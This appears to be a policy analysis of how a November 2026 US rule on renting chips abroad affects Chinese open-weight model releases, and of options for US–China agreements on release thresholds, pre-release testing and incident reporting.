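A new American rule may affect the timing of Chinese releases more than anything Beijing has done. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries.

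The rule applies to chip suppliers, who need an American licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units each, which would have been enough for the last stage of R1's training. Training a new flagship model from scratch takes thousands. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several connected sites.

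Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those providers completely. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027.

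Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at preventing distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule probably didn't cause the original delay, since it took effect when the model was already nearly due. Zhipu also has a reason to blame Washington for a missed deadline. Still, the report is some evidence against the bet in Interconnects that changes to distillation would not decide how well open models keep up.

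Later releases are not necessarily less open. A start-up with fewer chips can serve fewer customers itself, so it loses less business by letting other companies host its model. If American models pull further ahead, the company's reviewers and officials will also see a Chinese model as less dangerous by comparison. But a company that launches one flagship a year instead of two needs to earn more from each, which is a reason to keep it closed.

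A company that finished one flagship a year instead of two would probably make fewer open releases. If each flagship has a 61% chance of being released openly, two a year produce 1.2 open releases on average and one produces 0.6. Even if the slower pace raised the chance to 75%, the average would be only 0.75. Forecasters should therefore estimate how many models a company will finish separately from whether it will publish them, or they may mistake a shortage of chips for a change of policy.

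A shortage of computing power could also keep some models below MOFCOM's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.4 would need a licence only if it met one of MOFCOM's other two conditions, but GLM-5.5 would be well over the size limit.

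### Signs to watch

In this table, a sign marked as a large shift should change the forecast for the named factor by roughly 20 points or more, and one marked as a small shift should change it by about five.

| Sign | Factor it affects | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| The final catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases | State | Up, small |
| It requires ordinary licences for the largest open models | State | Down, large |
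| An "automatic" licence takes weeks, or MOFCOM asks for safety tests first | State | Down, medium |
| The CAC requires filing for weights as well as services | State | Down, medium |
| Several start-ups close their flagships within weeks of an official meeting | State | Down, large |
| DeepSeek publishes a model at its highest risk level, with reasons | Review | Up, medium |
| DeepSeek offers such a model only through its API | Review | Down, medium |
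| Investigators trace a major attack to downloaded Chinese weights | Review and state | Down, large |
| Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen4-Max | Company's wishes, for cloud providers | Up, medium |
| A listed start-up reports large fees from companies that host its open models | Company's wishes | Up, medium |
| A start-up's closed model earns much more than its open ones | Company's wishes | Down, medium |
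| A Chinese model leads the main rankings | All three | Down, medium |
| Washington refuses licences to overseas data centres with Chinese customers | Number of flagships | Fewer and later; effect on openness unclear |
| Party newspapers praise open source | State | Almost none |

Official praise ranks last because it has accompanied every policy so far.

Missed deadlines are more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that MiniMax is holding back M4's weights for safety tests and a 30% chance that it mainly wants the revenue. The weights have an 80% chance of appearing by 3 March if safety is the reason, and a 30% chance if revenue is. If the date passes without the weights or a published safety finding, the chance that revenue is the reason doubles to 60%. The forecaster should then lower the estimate of how much MiniMax wants to publish its next model, but keep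 the estimate for the state unchanged unless other companies also miss their dates.

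## What open release means for international safety agreements

If one country's companies withhold a dangerous AI ability and another country's companies publish it months later, the restriction only delays its spread. Suppose an American developer finds in January that its new model can break into hospital networks, and sells access only to customers it has checked. In July a Chinese company publishes the weights of a similar model. Anyone can then download that model, whatever American law requires. Beijing would have the same problem if it stopped Chinese releases while American or French companies kept publishing.

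### How much time a restriction buys

By most recent estimates, the best open models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is the most useful here because it measures skill at cyberattacks. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro fits that range, since Moonshot released its weights in November and it matched an Anthropic model from June. Tao (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, cites a gap that sounds much smaller, from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, so it is weak evidence about hacking or biology.

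In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from such a lead. If only American companies slowed down, the American lead would shrink, but perhaps by less than the length of the slowdown, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from.

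Defenders can use the months before an open release to repair their systems. After Anthropic's Mythos found unknown software flaws in April 2026, the company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

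Fixing a software flaw takes time because somebody must write a fix and everyone who uses the software must install it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fix is ready after one month and that each month after that, a fifth of the organisations still vulnerable install it. If an open model with the same hacking ability appears after four months, 51% of them are still vulnerable. The share falls to 26% after seven months and 9% after twelve. A few extra months before such a model appears therefore make a large difference to computer security.

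Short delays before releasing weights help much less in biology. Anthropic warned in a July 2026 statement on open weights that models might soon help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while producing a defence takes years even when a government spends heavily. A six-month delay would not give anyone time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Countries would need an agreement that keeps such an ability out of published weights for years.

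### Whether open weights help safety

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly than a closed one, because they can retrain it, test it without filters and publish the results without the developer's permission. In July many technology companies responded to reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models by signing a letter that made a related case. In a statement, Anthropic agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It disputed two other claims, that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

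The argument that open models help defenders is convincing for software, because a bank in Shanghai or Nairobi that was left out of Glasswing can use one to find flaws in its own code and fix them permanently. The argument fails for biological viruses, because reading a model's instructions for making a virus does not protect anybody.

Inspection also comes too late to prevent some harm. If a university finds that a model gives dangerous chemical advice, the developer can change a closed model for every user, but once the weights are published it can correct only the next version. Companies could get some of the benefit by giving outside researchers a private copy before release, but they would then choose their own inspectors.

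MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that the two countries could work on together. Anthropic's statement mentions training models in modules as one promising line of research. If developers could reliably leave a dangerous ability out of a model, they could publish the rest, and much of the disagreement about openness would disappear. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking skill, which suggests that developers can't yet do this well.

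### Who in Beijing could make a promise and keep it

The American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with a foreign partner at one level and with interests at home at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that a country's domestic interests would accept. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Acceptance can be a vote in parliament or any other domestic decision the deal needs to take effect. The theory therefore also works for China, where a ministry might have to write a rule and companies would have to follow it.

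Putnam distinguished between negotiators who deliberately break a promise and those who cannot get it carried out at home. The second problem matters more for Chinese open weights, because the officials who speak to foreigners have little control over what companies upload.

| Chinese body | What it could promise | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Joint statements and further talks | Another agency to write and enforce any rule |
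| MOFCOM | To refuse export licences for certain models | A final catalogue, and experts who can judge danger |
| CAC | Safety tests for public AI services | New authority over weights that nobody offers as a service |
| Companies | To change training, delay a release or keep a model closed | Assurance that rivals will do the same |
| Top leadership | An order that binds all of them | Accurate information from the ministries and companies |

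At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* names the CAC, the planning commission and the science and industry ministries as supporting agencies, but not MOFCOM, whose proposed licences are now the most direct legal means of stopping a release. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the American team consisted of technical experts while the Chinese team was more political, so the discussion moved from AI risks to trade and politics.

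In September 2026 China and the United States held their AI talks alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This brings AI closer to the officials who deal with exports. Either side can also more easily trade a safety measure for lower tariffs, and withdraw the measure if the tariff deal collapses.

The leadership could probably enforce a simple ban, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and all of them need official goodwill. A promise such as "no weights that substantially help someone make a biological weapon" would be harder to keep. Officials would have to decide what "substantially" means, and the companies would know more about their models than the officials did. The history of the 2023 rules and the draft export catalogue suggests that ministries and companies would bargain over such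 details.

Foreign demands can strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In both countries some officials already wanted the policy and used the foreign demand to win support for it. A Chinese official who wants safety tests could use an agreement with Washington in the same way. But an American demand for tests would weaken that official's case if it looked like an attempt to hold China back, because the official would then have to defend an American plan.

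Washington has a similar problem. In June it used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's closed models, but Cheung and Wang found that the government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. An American negotiator could not credibly ask China for limits without offering limits at home, and both open-source companies and the White House might reject them.

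### Where the talks stand

No agreement between the two governments is known to restrict the release of weights.

| Date | Step | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva | No rules of any kind |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a new AI dialogue | No limits, though Bessent wanted to keep models from "non-state actors" |
| July 2026 | 29 countries found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai | Wider access to models, with no known limits on release |
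| September 2026 | US and China set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel | No limits announced |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions | Not covered |

The September agreement created the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) had listed open-source risks among the subjects for the September talks, but the announced results included no measures on them.

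Before leaving for Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of their dialogue most relevant to open weights. After the summit, he announced that the two countries had agreed to involve humans in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company can publish any model without breaking it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

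The leaders also disagree about how far to cooperate. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". These statements leave room for shared tests and warnings but little for a treaty.

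MacCarthy and Schonander support this modest approach. They want technical experts to exchange methods without bargaining, and they would keep open-source policy off the agenda because Beijing would see pressure on it as a hidden way to restrain Chinese companies. They would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides had built some trust. Their advice makes a first meeting more likely to succeed. But open models improve every few months, and trust between Washington and Beijing may take years to build, so companies could publish dangerous weights before the governments are ready to discuss them.

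WAICO, by contrast, was founded to promote international cooperation and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing created a decade ago to provide development finance. WAICO's main offer is access to models that countries can already download. Cheung and Wang quote the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

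Many of WAICO's members joined to get better access to AI, so Beijing would lose some goodwill among them if it promised Washington to withhold strong models. The organisation could still be useful for safety. If its members asked for a standard set of tests before adopting a model, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to run them.

### A slowdown that depends on China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

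In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. Within days, China's commerce ministry called this further proof of American "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

In November Amodei still wanted both coordination with China and export controls, and called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On 6 December he said that the United States should join a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China, but that this was very unlikely. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he thought it more realistic that democracies would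 slow down and constrain China through security and export controls, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power.

Asked about this on 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and for measures to stop AI getting out of control (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). She neither accepted nor rejected a pause, but restated China's preference for a framework based on broad consensus, which Washington opposes.

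Few slowdown agreements could win domestic support in both China and the United States (in Putnam's terms, their win-sets barely overlap). Beijing is unlikely to accept a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls, since China would be agreeing to stay behind, but many Americans would reject a slowdown without those controls. Trump has argued that restrictions would give China an advantage, and Leavy (2026) takes the same view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

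A short slowdown needs less international agreement than a long one. Anthropic said in early December that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. That is about a tenth of a lead of 4 to 7 months over Chinese companies, so Anthropic can do it without waiting for China. A year-long pause would use up the whole lead if Chinese companies kept going at the same speed.

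These proposals deal with how fast companies build models, and a pause in training would not remove published weights from circulation. During a pause, anyone with enough chips could train K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with K3. An agreement would have to cover further training of downloaded models as well as the training of new ones. The more capable the published weights were when a pause began, the more countries and companies would have to take part.

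### Safety and commercial advantage in American policy

The United States has taken several measures in response to Chinese open models, for different reasons. Quartz (2026) reported in July that officials were exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open weights. In the autumn, according to Tao, the government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services, while Microsoft was offering the company's R1 model to customers. In November Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

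Chinese commentators attribute such warnings to fear of competition, as in the China Daily opinion piece *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes directly with Chinese open-source models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American writer Karpf (2026) similarly objected to letting Amodei set the pace, because his company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

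Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has never asked for a ban on open weights. He wrote in the July statement that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that these would have to include China.

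Both sides have commercial interests, so it is more useful to ask whom each proposal would burden. A ban on American companies using Chinese weights would mostly help American developers, and would leave the files online for everyone else. Chip controls directly burden Chinese companies and American chipmakers while protecting the lead of companies such as Anthropic, although they may also delay dangerous models. Tests that apply equally to Claude and Kimi would burden the company asking for them, which makes them the easiest of the three to defend as a safety measure, provided the pass mark has no hidden bias towards closed models.

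Chinese companies gain users from open release and their government gains influence, so Chinese praise for openness is no more disinterested than American warnings. Ma quotes the Chinese academic Liu Wei accusing Americans of using security as a tool of competition, in an article that also praises MiniMax for withholding its weights on security grounds.

### Shared danger thresholds

The two governments could agree to bar companies from openly releasing models with certain abilities. Biology is the most promising place to start. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest. Few customers need a model that can design a dangerous virus,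 so companies would lose little by leaving that ability out.

Limits on cyberattack capabilities would be much harder to agree on. A threshold low enough to exclude models capable of serious hacking might also exclude every leading coding model, and both governments want hacking capabilities for their own security services.

In China, MOFCOM could enforce a threshold by banning exports of models that cross it. It would need help from scientists, since its draft catalogue mostly sorts large models by size, ranking and training data. Huang Li's proposed list of models that companies may not publish is closer to what such an agreement would need. DeepSeek's release levels would need changes to work as a treaty limit, because a model's level can fall when a rival publishes something stronger.

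Moonshot, Zhipu and other start-ups that rely on publishing their best models would lose the most if an agreement restricted the open release of a broad range of models. Alibaba, ByteDance and the large American developers already keep their flagships closed, so they would lose little and might gain customers. Poorer countries would lose access to some models but would be safer from misuse, which they may be least able to withstand.

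Violations would be easy to detect, because any government can download and test published weights. But by then it would be too late to withdraw the model, so the agreement would have to rely on checks before release and penalties for the developer. The threshold would also need a margin for later training, because a model that barely passes at release may fail after an outsider has improved it. If only two countries took part, the agreement would again help only until a company in a third country caught up.

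### Testing before release

Governments could require tests without first agreeing on which results should block a release. Each would test whether its own companies' models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or lead to loss of control, using methods the two sides had shared. This goes only slightly further than the exchange Bessent expects from the dialogue.

China has no obvious agency to oversee the testing of open-weight models. The CAC has the most experience requiring companies to test models, but its filing procedure covers public services and focuses on political content. MOFCOM learns about some releases in advance through export registration, but it has no known laboratory for testing them. It might work for MOFCOM to require the tests and for a technical institute, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to run them. The CAC would have reason to resist, because a new testing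 system under MOFCOM would reduce the CAC's influence over AI.

Any developer would lose some time to the tests, but companies that already employ safety teams, such as DeepSeek, would find them easier than smaller rivals. The UK and US institutes published their results on K3 four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, which was too late for the company to retrain the model and keep its release date. A test that could change a release would have to start weeks earlier.

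Compliance is easier to check for open models than for closed ones. If a Chinese institute tested an open model and reported that it could not help with biological weapons, American scientists could download the model and repeat the test. Chinese scientists could not do the same with the weights of Claude or GPT, so Beijing might reasonably complain that only American companies' claims had to be taken on trust.

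Amodei's embedded evaluators would reduce this imbalance if Chinese officials trusted them, but neither government is likely to let the other's experts work inside its leading laboratories. American and Chinese institutes could begin by separately testing models that are already public, such as K3.1 Pro, then comparing their results and finding the reasons for any differences. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn how far to trust the other's later reports. They would still have to protect the most sensitive biology questions, which could help someone make a weapon.

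### Incident reporting

Of the three ideas, the two governments have so far agreed to set up only the incident channel. The White House did not define an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Tsinghua centre warns that China or the United States could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other. Suppose a gang in a third country retrains a Chinese open model and uses it to shut down a port in Texas. American investigators recognise the model and suspect the Chinese state. Beijing could quickly tell Washington which model was involved, what its developer knows about its weaknesses, and that the Chinese government had no part in the attack. Washington might not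 believe the denial, but the technical details would help it respond.

China's foreign ministry could pass on alerts about attacks, but it would be among the last to learn of one. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security are better placed to receive reports from companies and victims. The Ministry of State Security might object to sharing information about weaknesses in Chinese systems or models. China would need one office with authority to collect reports from all of these agencies and send an alert within hours.

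Open weights make these reports harder to collect because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A useful reporting system would therefore include hosting companies, security firms and the organisations under attack, many of which are outside both countries.

Almost everyone would gain from faster warnings, although the developer named in a report might lose customers and investors. Compliance is difficult to check because a lack of reports can mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed an incident or that officials hid one. Governments could compare the alerts they receive with what victims and security firms later publish. That would expose repeated omissions by companies but work poorly for attacks by the two governments' own intelligence services, which neither government is likely to report.
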